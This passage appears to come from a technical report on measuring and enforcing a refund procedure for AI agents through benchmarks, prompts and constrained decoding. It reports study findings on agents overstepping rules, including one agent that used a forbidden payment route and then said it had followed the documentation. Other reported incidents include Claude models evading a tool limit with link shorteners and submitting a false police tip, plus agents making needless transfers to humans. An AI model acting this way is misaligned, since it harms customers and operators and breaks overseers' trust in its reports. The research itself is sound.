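Skipped steps account for about three quarters of the failures. The calls that agents skipped most often were mostly lookups, which don't change the database. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6, the strongest of the six models overall, made six lookups in every attempt and then correctly changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it in all five attempts.

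The 2% for wrong order leaves out some violations of ordering rules, so the low figure does not make those rules unimportant. If an agent opens an order and never verifies the customer, this classification records a missing call, whereas the automaton for R1 records a violation as soon as the order opens. A guard that enforces R1 would stop this run as well as one that verifies the customer too late. The percentages count checks rather than runs, so one forgotten lookup can be counted more than once.

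Agents can also be too cautious. In the three domains taken from τ²-bench, the most common forbidden call was a transfer to a human when the policy required the agent to handle the request itself.

Three other benchmarks test whether agents follow standard operating procedures, the written instructions that organisations give their staff. SOPBench uses programs to check whether each action was permitted, whether the database is correct and whether the agent completed the procedure. According to Yu and colleagues, it too found agents reaching correct results by incorrect procedures. SOP-Bench, a separate project, uses industrial procedures written by experts in each field, and SOP-Maze draws its tasks from business data. Yu and colleagues list SOP-Bench as not grading the process, but Anand and colleagues say it does.

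### From steps to runs

If the agent complies 98% of the time at each of ten independent steps, about 82% of its runs will be clean (0.98¹⁰), about the same share as in the earlier example of twenty steps at 99%. To reach 99% clean runs, it would need to comply about 99.9% of the time at each step.

Steps are seldom independent, because an agent that has misread the policy may break several rules in the same run. If an agent follows each of ten steps in 98% of runs, the share of runs with no violations could range from 80%, if no two violations occur in the same run, to 98%, if they always occur together. Counting the runs with no violations is therefore better than multiplying the rates for individual steps.

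A test with no violations also doesn't rule out a low violation rate. An agent that breaks the procedure in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a violation. So 300 clean runs are still compatible with a true rate near 1%, which would mean about 500 violations a year for a shop with 50,000 refund sessions a year. As a rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit on the violation rate after n clean runs is about 3/n, so the shop would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

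This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real traffic. Repeating the same tasks does not give independent runs. In the τ-bench experiment by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of retail runs. If all runs were independent, it would have passed all four attempts on 0.79⁴, or 39%, of the tasks. It did so on 58%, because some tasks were much easier for it than others. In the extreme case, where each task always turns out the same way, running 30 tasks ten times each gives only as much information as 30 runs, so the upper limit after 300 clean runs would be almost 10%.

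### Errors in the measurement

Some apparent violations are mistakes in the test. The airline policy in τ²-bench prohibits changes to basic economy flights but allows customers to upgrade their cabin. It does not specify whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight, yet the benchmark accepts only one answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that gaps like this affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Three models averaged 37% on these tasks and 51% on the others. Excluding the seven tasks raises GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%.

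The next version, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. It now permits the upgrade-and-change workaround in one task and rejects it in another. The retail policy also has gaps. For example, it doesn't say whether a failed attempt counts towards a limit of one modification. Cao found that these gaps did no damage because the tools blocked further changes before agents could act on different readings.

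Reference answers can also be wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) cites audits that found τ-bench answers that contradict the written policy. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Expert review can miss defects too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit a set of scientific tasks that nine subject experts had helped check. The audit found 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one, the instructions required chemical notation, but the grading script searched for drug names.

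Gaps in coverage, by contrast, make agents look safer than they are. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that the airline tasks in τ³-bench challenge only 31% to 46% of the policy's items. To avoid such gaps, the refund procedure needs tests that push the agent to break each rule. A test of R3, for example, could have the simulated customer say that the original card has expired and ask for the money on a new one.

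Simulated customers also make mistakes. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, has a label for customers who supply details that are not in their instructions, such as a postcode. In the refund procedure, an invented postcode would make the identity check fail even if the agent followed the procedure correctly. Cao and colleagues found that their simulator sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no chance to act. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

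Another problem with model judges is that when violations are rare, most of the runs they flag can be clean. In the CXBench comparison, the judge caught 83 of the 93 runs that the expert failed and wrongly failed four of the 27 that the expert passed. If these rates held for an agent that breaks the procedure in 1% of runs, then in 1,000 runs the judge would catch about nine of the ten violations and wrongly flag about 147 clean runs. Someone would have to read all the flagged runs to find the real violations, so it makes sense to use code for every rule that code can check.

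AgentPex, from Sharma, Barke and Zorn's *Willful Disobedience*, also uses a model to extract the rules from the agent's prompt before it checks the traces. This saves work, but if the model misreads a rule, the verdicts on that rule can be wrong for every trace.

### Conformance and completion

Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. On its own, it rewards inaction, as in the earlier example of an agent that never refunds anyone. Scores for results can also reward inaction. In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the request, so leaving the database unchanged is correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

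A low rate of false passes can be just as misleading. In CXBench, false passes made up 11.4% of healthcare runs, the lowest share of any domain, compared with 88.6% in banking. The healthcare share was low because agents reached the right result in only 13.6% of runs, which left few that could be false passes, and not because they were more careful. Only 2.1% of healthcare runs passed both checks, compared with 5.7% in banking, where agents reached the right result in 94.3% of runs.

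A shop therefore needs to report conformance, task completion, and the share of runs that achieve both. Correct refusals have to count as completions, because a session in which the customer fails the identity check should end without a refund. Each rule's violation rate should count only cases where the rule applied. If 100 of 1,000 sessions include a refund and ten of those lack the notice, the agent broke R5 after 10% of refunds, although only 1% of sessions contain a violation.

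## Stating the procedure in the prompt

The simplest way to control the refund agent is to write the five rules into its prompt. Like any other text, an added rule shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next. In the earlier example, the candidates after "First I will" were "verify" at 0.55, "refund" at 0.35 and "ask" at 0.10. Adding R1 to the prompt might change these made-up probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, making the wrong word, "refund", less than half as likely.

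A prompt cannot reduce the chance of a wrong token to zero, because softmax gives every token some probability. Always picking the most likely token removes the randomness, but doesn't help when that token is wrong. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, classify prompting as control before decoding, which biases what the model will write but does not intervene while the model writes. They add that prompts do not inherently support rules about sequence and timing. The automaton for R1 changes state when the identity check succeeds, but the sentence in the prompt stays the same, so the model has to work out from the conversation whether the check has happened.

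### How many rules a prompt can hold

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules. Five rules were always present, such as a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The others required or prohibited particular words, and code checked them all. The share of essays that broke no rule fell steeply:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
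|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

More rules give a model more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the fall. If Claude Sonnet 5 had been as reliable on each rule at 40 rules as it was at 10, about 77% of its essays (0.938⁴) would have been clean, not 24%. Perhaps a short essay had too little room for all 40 rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoided this problem by using rules that replace one word with another in meaningless text, where following one rule never makes another harder to follow. Even so, GPT-4o mini, now an old model, could follow only about 37 of these rules at 95% accuracy.

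Five refund rules are well within these limits, but a shop's prompt usually also covers tone, privacy, delivery and other topics. AgentIF is a benchmark built from the prompts of real agent applications, and the best model tested on it fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, according to the literature Kutomanov reviews. Deleting a dozen rules about tone may therefore improve compliance with R1 more than rewording R1 would.

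Eliav compared bulleted markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and found that layout made little difference for most models. With Gemini Flash, however, compliance at 40 rules was 18 points lower with prose than with plain text. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth. Developers therefore need to test these choices on the model they will use.

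### Examples, checklists and written reasoning

A worked example shows the model a short session that follows the procedure, perhaps one in which the identity check fails and the agent leaves the order closed. Models tend to continue patterns in the text they are given, so the example makes the same sequence more likely. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect for opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far a prompt can shift a model's stated views, a small Qwen model scored 0.60 with one sample statement in the prompt and 0.85 with five. This is weak evidence about procedures, because stating an opinion doesn't require remembering a later step. Examples can also mislead. If every sample session ends in a refund, the model may treat a refund as the normal ending.

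A prompt can include a checklist and instruct the model to tick off each step before it acts. This is meant to prevent omissions, which made up most of the errors at high rule counts in IFScale, a benchmark with up to 500 instructions (also reviewed by Kutomanov). But the model fills in the checklist itself, and agents in the HANDBOOK.md test confidently reported following rules they had broken, so ticked steps still have to be checked against the trace.

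Step-by-step reasoning gives a model a chance to work out which rule applies. On IFScale, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost perfectly up to a critical number of instructions and then declined quickly, while several other models declined steadily. But a model can work out the right rule and still not follow it, and in one clinical test step-by-step reasoning lowered compliance.

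### Long conversations and reminders

The rules have a fixed length, while the conversation keeps growing. If a model spread its attention evenly across the text, the prompt's share would shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the length of the text, according to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026). A 1,000-token set of rules would get 25% of the attention in a 4,000-token conversation and 2.5% in a 40,000-token one. Real models do not spread attention evenly, and attention weights do not reliably show which information a model uses, according to the same paper.

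The decline in compliance is well documented. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In SEQUOR, a 50-turn test covered in Kutomanov's review, compliance fell from the first turn to the last by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once.

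Models can often still state a rule they have stopped following. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models on rules about matters such as numbers, formats and roles. Depending on the model, the rule was fully retained in 62.4% to 100% of the tests. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still recall the rule when asked. Excluding one fragile model that influenced this figure, the share was 84.4%. In the refund procedure, an agent could correctly explain that every refund needs the customer's agreement and then pay the second one without asking.

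Reminders still help. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov describes, three models answered questions about images while requirements accumulated over up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The shop's software could repeat just R5, right after each refund. On models such as Claude Fable 5.2, it should add the reminder as a new message, because changing earlier messages can make the request fail. The benefit may not last. In the SEQUOR study, replacing a constraint halfway through a conversation brought compliance back to its initial level, but compliance then fell faster than before.

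### Which instructions take priority

Chat interfaces label each message with a role, and providers train models to favour some roles over others when instructions conflict. System instructions usually rank first, followed by the developer's, then the user's, with documents and tool results below them. Some interfaces have no separate developer role, so developers put their rules in the system prompt. A refund rule in the system prompt should therefore override a customer's request to skip it.

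The model learns in training a tendency to follow this ranking. It reads all the messages as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the decoding loop prevents a lower-ranked instruction from overriding a higher-ranked one. Dong and colleagues used a benchmark in which the system prompt restricts a model to one field, such as medicine, and instructs it to refuse other questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 17.9% of the off-topic questions, and 1.4% of those disguised to get past the restriction. It is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Eliav's comparison of system and user messages does not show whether models follow the ranking when instructions conflict, because the user never asked for anything that conflicted with the rules.

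### Rules that agents read and then broke

Many workplace rules are in documents, which are near the bottom of the ranking. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters, using 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools. In each scenario, a user hands over a routine job and leaves, and the agent cannot finish it without breaking a rule. For example, a payment may need two signatures but have only one. The people who could approve an exception are away, so the agent has to do what is allowed, stop and report.

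In one version of each scenario, the user stated the rule. In another, the rule appeared only in a document that the task pointed to. A third version had no rule, to check whether agents were simply too cautious to act. The two versions with a rule were run both with and without persistence. In persistent runs, the prompt told the agent not to stop until the job was fully done. If it stopped early, the software sent it back to work up to six times, using messages labeled as not coming from the user. Twelve open models completed 13,968 runs, and code checked the logs and the final state for violations.

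| Model | User states rule | User states rule, persistent | Rule in document | Rule in document, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.9% | 15.5% | 64.9% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.4% | 11.9% | 59.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 12.4% | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17.0% | 23.2% | 64.9% | 79.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.2% | 14.9% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.2% | 12.4% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
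| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 1.5% | 7.2% | 6.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| **Average** | **4.7%** | **8.5%** | **32.2%** | **43.6%** |

The average violation rate for rules in documents is 32.2%, but no individual model is close to it. Without persistence, six models broke these rules in at least half of their runs, and the other six in at most 6.2%. Inaction alone does not explain the second group's low rates. When no rule prohibited the action, GLM 5.3, which is in that group, took it in 94.3% of runs, compared with 79.4% for gpt-oss-120b.

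In 98.3% of the 1,016 violations of document rules in persistent runs, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5, used as a judge, read 98 of these violations, all from tasks on which the violating model had complied without persistence. In 87 of them (89%), the agent had written the rule down before acting. Across the judge's whole sample, which also included rules stated by the user, 83% of the violating agents cited the user's goal as a reason.

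In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that lacked a signature. It first stopped and reported the problem. After the second message sending it back to work, it noted that an alternative payment option was meant for payments the bank had returned, but used that option anyway and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the same rule, the model kept refusing through all six messages.

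Half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before any such message, so the opening instruction to finish the job was enough to cause them. Developers often write such instructions to stop agents from giving up early. In the refund procedure, an instruction like this might help the agent follow R5, which requires a further step, but make it more likely to break the other four rules.

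The ranking of instructions may not explain the whole gap between the two positions. A user who states the rule also identifies the items it covers, but when the rule is in a document, the agent has to use the tools to work out which items it covers. The overall rates are also high by design, since in every scenario with a rule, the agent can't fully complete the task without breaking the rule. Lee and colleagues tested no closed models and used only one agent framework.

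### When the model can act

A prompt that works in conversation may fail once the model has tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. The models received the same requests and rules with and without a transfer tool, in 1,500 test cases. The software always picked the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the models' rule violations.

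Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never wrote anything that broke the policy. With it, the model made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary cases and in 85% of cases that described the transfer ambiguously, for example as an internal correction. In one case, it refused in text to move $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it made two $1,000 transfers.

According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral 7B gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. With tools, its violation rate ranged from zero in ordinary cases to 76% in ambiguous ones. Both models were old by 2026, and most of the requests were deliberate stress tests, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The comparison is also between what a model writes and what it does, which are different kinds of behaviour. Still,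 the results are a good reason to test a refund prompt with the tools connected, in a sandbox where no money moves.

### Conduct outside benchmarks

Benchmarks can overstate how often agents misbehave. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct.

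Failures also occur in real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

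Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages, used a police tip form to send a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A person would probably have taken the ban on destructive submissions to cover a false police tip.

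A list of prohibited actions leaves unlisted actions open to interpretation. R1, for example, has to cover searching for orders as well as opening them. The link shorteners are a different problem, because the agent used them to get around a limit in its tool, and better wording in the prompt might not have prevented that.

### Amplifying the system prompt

People who run a model on their own machines can strengthen a prompt without rewriting it. Dong and colleagues compute the logits twice at each step, once with the custom system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerate the difference:

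p(next token) = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

Here z_sys and z_def are the logits under the custom and default prompts, and α sets how strongly the formula amplifies the difference between them. At α = 0, this is ordinary decoding with the custom prompt. The formula multiplies each token's probability under the custom prompt by (p_sys / p_def)^α, then rescales the results to add up to one. This favors tokens that are more likely under the custom prompt than under the default one.

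In the example at the start of this section, R1 lowered the probability of "refund" from 0.35 to 0.15. If the original probabilities are the default, α = 1 lowers it to about 0.05 and α = 2 to about 0.02. The probability never reaches zero, so this method still only influences the output.

On a test of instructions that code can check, α = 1 raised strict accuracy for all five models, by 1.1 to 8.5 points. At α = 2, four of the five did worse than with no amplification. On the test that restricts models to one field, α = 1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 17.9% to 60.6%, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 98.9% to 72.5%. A refund agent with this problem would turn away customers who are entitled to refunds. Acceptance fell for all five models in the paper's main results, contrary to the claim in its text that acceptance stays stable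 or rises.

Replacing the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour worked better. At α = 3, Llama refused 62.8% of ordinary off-topic questions but still only 4.8% of disguised ones, and it accepted 96.2% of legitimate questions. The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the logits inside the decoding loop, which hosted services generally do not offer. The tested models are also old or small by current standards.

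### The refund rules as a prompt

For a prompt, the five rules should name the tools and tell the agent what to do when it cannot continue:

| Rule | Possible wording | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Do not open an order or read its details in any other way until `verify_identity` has succeeded in this session. | **Wrong order:** the customer gives an order number and sounds urgent, and the agent looks it up first. |
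| R2 | Before each refund, state the terms and wait for the customer to agree. If the answer is unclear, ask again. | **Drift:** the agent asks before the first refund but not the second. |
| R3 | Refund only to the original payment method. If that is impossible, pass the case to a person. | **Wrong content:** the agent accepts a new card because the customer says the old one has expired. |
| R4 | Check the order's refund history. If it shows a refund, do not pay another. | **Skipped step:** the agent never checks the history. |
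| R5 | After a refund, call `send_notice` before closing the session. | **Skipped step:** the customer says goodbye and the agent closes the session. |

Rationalisation can affect any of the five, for example when an agent treats a customer's impatience as agreement to the terms. R5 may be the most likely to fail. In a 2026 experiment by Mittal, reviewed by Kutomanov, models had to follow formatting rules while working on a second task. Compliance fell by up to 50% for requirements due at the end of the answer but hardly fell for prohibitions. R3's wording gives the agent a permitted way to stop, which may reduce the pressure to find an exception.

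Prompting is nevertheless a sensible first control. It adds a few hundred tokens per session, works on any hosted model, and takes minutes to change. It also covers rules about meaning, such as R2, which depends on whether a customer's reply amounts to agreement.

The same prompt also works better with a better model, as the spread of results in Unfinished-Bench shows. Newer models don't always do better, since Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer both came out in 2026 and are in the group that broke document rules most often. GLM 5.3 broke no user-stated rules in 388 runs, but those runs covered only 97 scenarios. If each scenario counts once, its violation rate could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/n rule of thumb.

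## Limiting which tokens the model may emit

Unlike a prompt, constrained decoding can rule tokens out completely, so the output must fit a formal pattern. It can enforce a procedure only to the extent that the procedure appears in the text the pattern covers.

### The masking loop

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the standard algorithm, which repeats four steps:

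1. From the text so far, the software determines how far the output has got through the pattern. This position is the current state.
2. It tests every token in the vocabulary and keeps those after which a valid output is still possible. The result is a mask m, with 1 for each allowed token and 0 for each forbidden one.
3. It sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity. Softmax then gives them zero probability and rescales the rest to add up to one.
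4. It samples a token, appends it to the text and starts again, until the pattern is complete.

If p(i) is the model's probability for token i, the masked probability is:

q(i) = m(i) p(i) / Σⱼ m(j) p(j)

Suppose a refund call must have the form `{"order":4812,"to":"original"}`. The order number can be any four digits, and the refund tool interprets `original` as the payment method on the order. With made-up probabilities, four of the steps might look like this:

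| Text so far | Model's leading candidates | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.60, `{"` 0.30, `{` 0.10 | `{"` 0.75, `{` 0.25 |
| `{"` | `to` 0.50, `order` 0.40, `amount` 0.10 | `order` 1.00 |
| `{"order":` | `481` 0.80, `"` 0.15, `null` 0.05 | `481` 1.00 |
| `{"order":4812,"to":"` | `card` 0.55, `original` 0.36, `paypal` 0.05, `orig` 0.04 | `original` 0.90, `orig` 0.10 |

Without the mask, the last step would break R3 in 60% of runs. The mask prevents this by allowing only the original payment method in the call. But the model may have had a reason to write `card`, such as the customer saying that the old card had expired. The agent should then pass the case to a person, which the mask makes impossible by this point.

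### From patterns to masks

A regular expression is a compact notation for simple patterns. For example, `[0-9]{4}` means four digits. A finite automaton can check whether text matches the expression just as the automaton for R1 checks a trace, but it reads characters instead of events. Because it has a fixed number of states, it cannot match arbitrarily deep nested brackets. A context-free grammar can describe them because its rules may refer to themselves. A list, for instance, is a pair of brackets around items, and an item may be another list. Software that follows a grammar keeps a stack of the rules it has started but not finished.

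Developers often supply a schema for JSON, a common text format for data, and the software translates it into an automaton or a grammar so that they don't have to write one. The schema lists an object's fields, their types and which fields are mandatory.

Conditions that link several fields can make an automaton very large. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes pairs of numbers and needs at least one complete pair. A deterministic automaton, which is always in exactly one state, grows exponentially with the number of pairs, while a nondeterministic one, which can follow several possibilities at once, grows linearly. For a grammar of SQL, a database query language, the deterministic automaton needed 57,263 states and the nondeterministic one needed 7,999.

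Those figures are for automata that read characters, but a model emits tokens. The token `{"` covers two characters and `original` covers eight, and the model can also spell `original` as `orig` and `inal`. The software therefore has to check each token's characters against the pattern. Doing this for the whole vocabulary at every step is slow. Maninger and colleagues' unoptimised prototype cut one model's speed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10.

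Outlines, a software library that Willard and Louf introduced in 2023, calculates the allowed tokens for every state of the automaton in advance, so it only has to look them up during generation. This is harder for grammars because the number of possible stacks has no limit. However, the current position within a rule is enough to accept or reject most tokens. XGrammar, a later system, stores those results and checks only the few remaining tokens against the full stack.

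Agents created a new problem because the available tools, and therefore the grammar, can change with every request. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated requests that each drew 100 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar recurred, but about 80% of the parts did. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for the parts, and can delay calculating a mask until the model reaches the state that needs it. On a set of function-calling conversations, preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar. In tests with four small models, generation was at most 6% slower than without constraints. The developers have built the system into SGLang and vLLM, a similar open-source program.

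XGrammar-2 can also switch a constraint on and off within one reply. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a tag that opens a tool call. The grammar for that tool's arguments then applies until the call is complete, after which the model goes back to ordinary text. A refund agent can therefore explain the terms in its own words and still write a well-formed call.

### How masking distorts the output

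A mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach it. Suppose the refund call must give a reason before the destination, and the destination must again be `original`. The model would choose `card_expired` as the reason 90% of the time and `item_damaged` 10% of the time. After `card_expired`, it would write `original` in only 1% of cases, because an expired card is a reason to send the money elsewhere. After `item_damaged`, it would write `original` in 90% of cases.

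| Reason | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of the model's valid outputs | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `card_expired` | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| `item_damaged` | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

If the model wrote many calls freely and the shop kept only the valid ones, about 9% of the kept calls would begin with `card_expired`. With masking, 90% do. The mask allows both reasons because either can lead to a valid call. After `card_expired`, it forces the model to write `original` as the destination, although the model would almost always have written something else. The resulting call is valid but sends money to an expired card.

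Dang and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a model that writes three random bits under a pattern that allows exactly one 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should be equally likely. Masking produces 100 half the time, because the first bit is still 1 half the time and 100 is the only allowed string that starts with 1.

### Remedies for the distortion

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely, discards invalid outputs and tries again. This gives exactly the right distribution. In the refund example 9.9% of outputs are valid, so each valid call takes about ten attempts. With a complicated pattern, the model might almost never produce a valid output.

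To get the same distribution in a single pass, software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that a valid output follows:

q(next token) ∝ p(next token) × P(valid ending | text so far and next token)

Park and colleagues named this goal grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that sampling exactly from this distribution is intractable, so practical methods approximate it.

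One of these methods, sequential Monte Carlo, develops several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. Suppose ten particles have reached the destination field, nine with `card_expired` and one with `item_damaged`. The software weights each particle by the total probability the model gave to the tokens the mask allows, which is 0.01 for each `card_expired` particle and 0.90 for the `item_damaged` one. It then draws ten new particles in proportion to these weights. The `item_damaged` particle has 0.90 of the total weight of 0.99, or 91%, which is the correct share.

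This works only if at least one particle chose `item_damaged`. With ten particles, none chooses it in 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰), and with four, none chooses it in 66% (0.9⁴). More particles make the result more accurate but require more computation.

Dang and colleagues, in a 2026 ICML paper, improve the choices that the particles make. They first address a separate weakness of ordinary masks, which allow a model to keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit with none of them closed. Their method works backwards from the automaton's final states to find which states can still finish within the remaining tokens, and masks every token that leads elsewhere. They tested it on function calls by Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of 128 tokens. Ordinary masks with four particles produced valid JSON in 95.3% of cases, and the new masks did so in every case. The new masks slowed generation by 10% relative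 to unconstrained generation, compared with 8% for ordinary masks.

A second version also estimates how likely a valid ending is. It trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model, and combines it with the automaton to calculate this probability. With 16 particles, this raised the share of correct function calls from 69.7% to 71.6%, but generation with the largest hidden Markov model took about ten times as long as without constraints. With a single particle, database queries were less accurate than with ordinary masking (56.2% against 59.8%). The gain in accuracy is modest for the extra time, and even in the best case more than a quarter of the function calls were valid but wrong.

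For the refund agent, a perfect correction could make matters worse. If the customer's card really has expired, the corrected distribution still gives `item_damaged` as the reason in 91% of calls, because the model is more likely to reach `original` that way. The correction restores the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs, but all of those outputs may be false. A better fix is to add a valid alternative to the pattern, such as passing the case to a person.

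### Format limits and reasoning

Masking also revived an older worry that a model reasons less well when it has to write in a fixed format. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and two other formats and found that strict formats often lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. All of its JSON-mode replies on this task put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

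Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed these results on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. According to dylancastillo.co's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), the rebuttal showed that for Llama 3 8B, the losses came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers. The post still supports Tam and colleagues' general point that structured output can hurt performance. Tam and colleagues had found much smaller differences with GPT-4o mini and a newer schema feature. The model scored 91.7% on school mathematics with the schema and 94.6% in free text, and did slightly better with the schema on the last-letter task.

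In newer work, Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format. They gave six open models questions in mathematics, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when a grammar mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer mathematics questions in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

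Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the loss depends on how much spare capacity a model has for the task. The experiments used prompts, not masks, to request a long JSON structure for hard mathematics problems. In one condition, the model reasoned in free text before converting its solution to JSON.

| Model | Free text | Reasoning first, then JSON | JSON throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
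| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 82.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 58.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 56.7% | 37.4% |

Fan's test differed from that of Lee and colleagues, so the large loss for Haiku 4.5 does not necessarily contradict their results. Fan's structure had fields for the problem, the known values, the approach and each step with its verification, while Lee and colleagues asked only for reasoning and an answer. Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that hit the length limit before finishing. GPT-4o mini's loss persisted with four times the limit, so the length limit does not explain all the losses.

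The worst result came from forcing GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call. It scored 10%, against 60% in free text, because it wrote only the call's arguments and no reasoning. Similarly, if developers force an agent to call `issue_refund`, the model can't write out its reasoning about whether a refund is allowed before making the call.

The remedy is to let the model reason before applying the constraint. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this within one reply by switching on the mask only after the model writes a trigger token. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a free answer followed by a second pass to format it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Hidden reasoning before the answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. Many current models already reason before they answer, so the loss of accuracy probably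 matters most for small models and for forced calls.

### Valid calls with wrong contents

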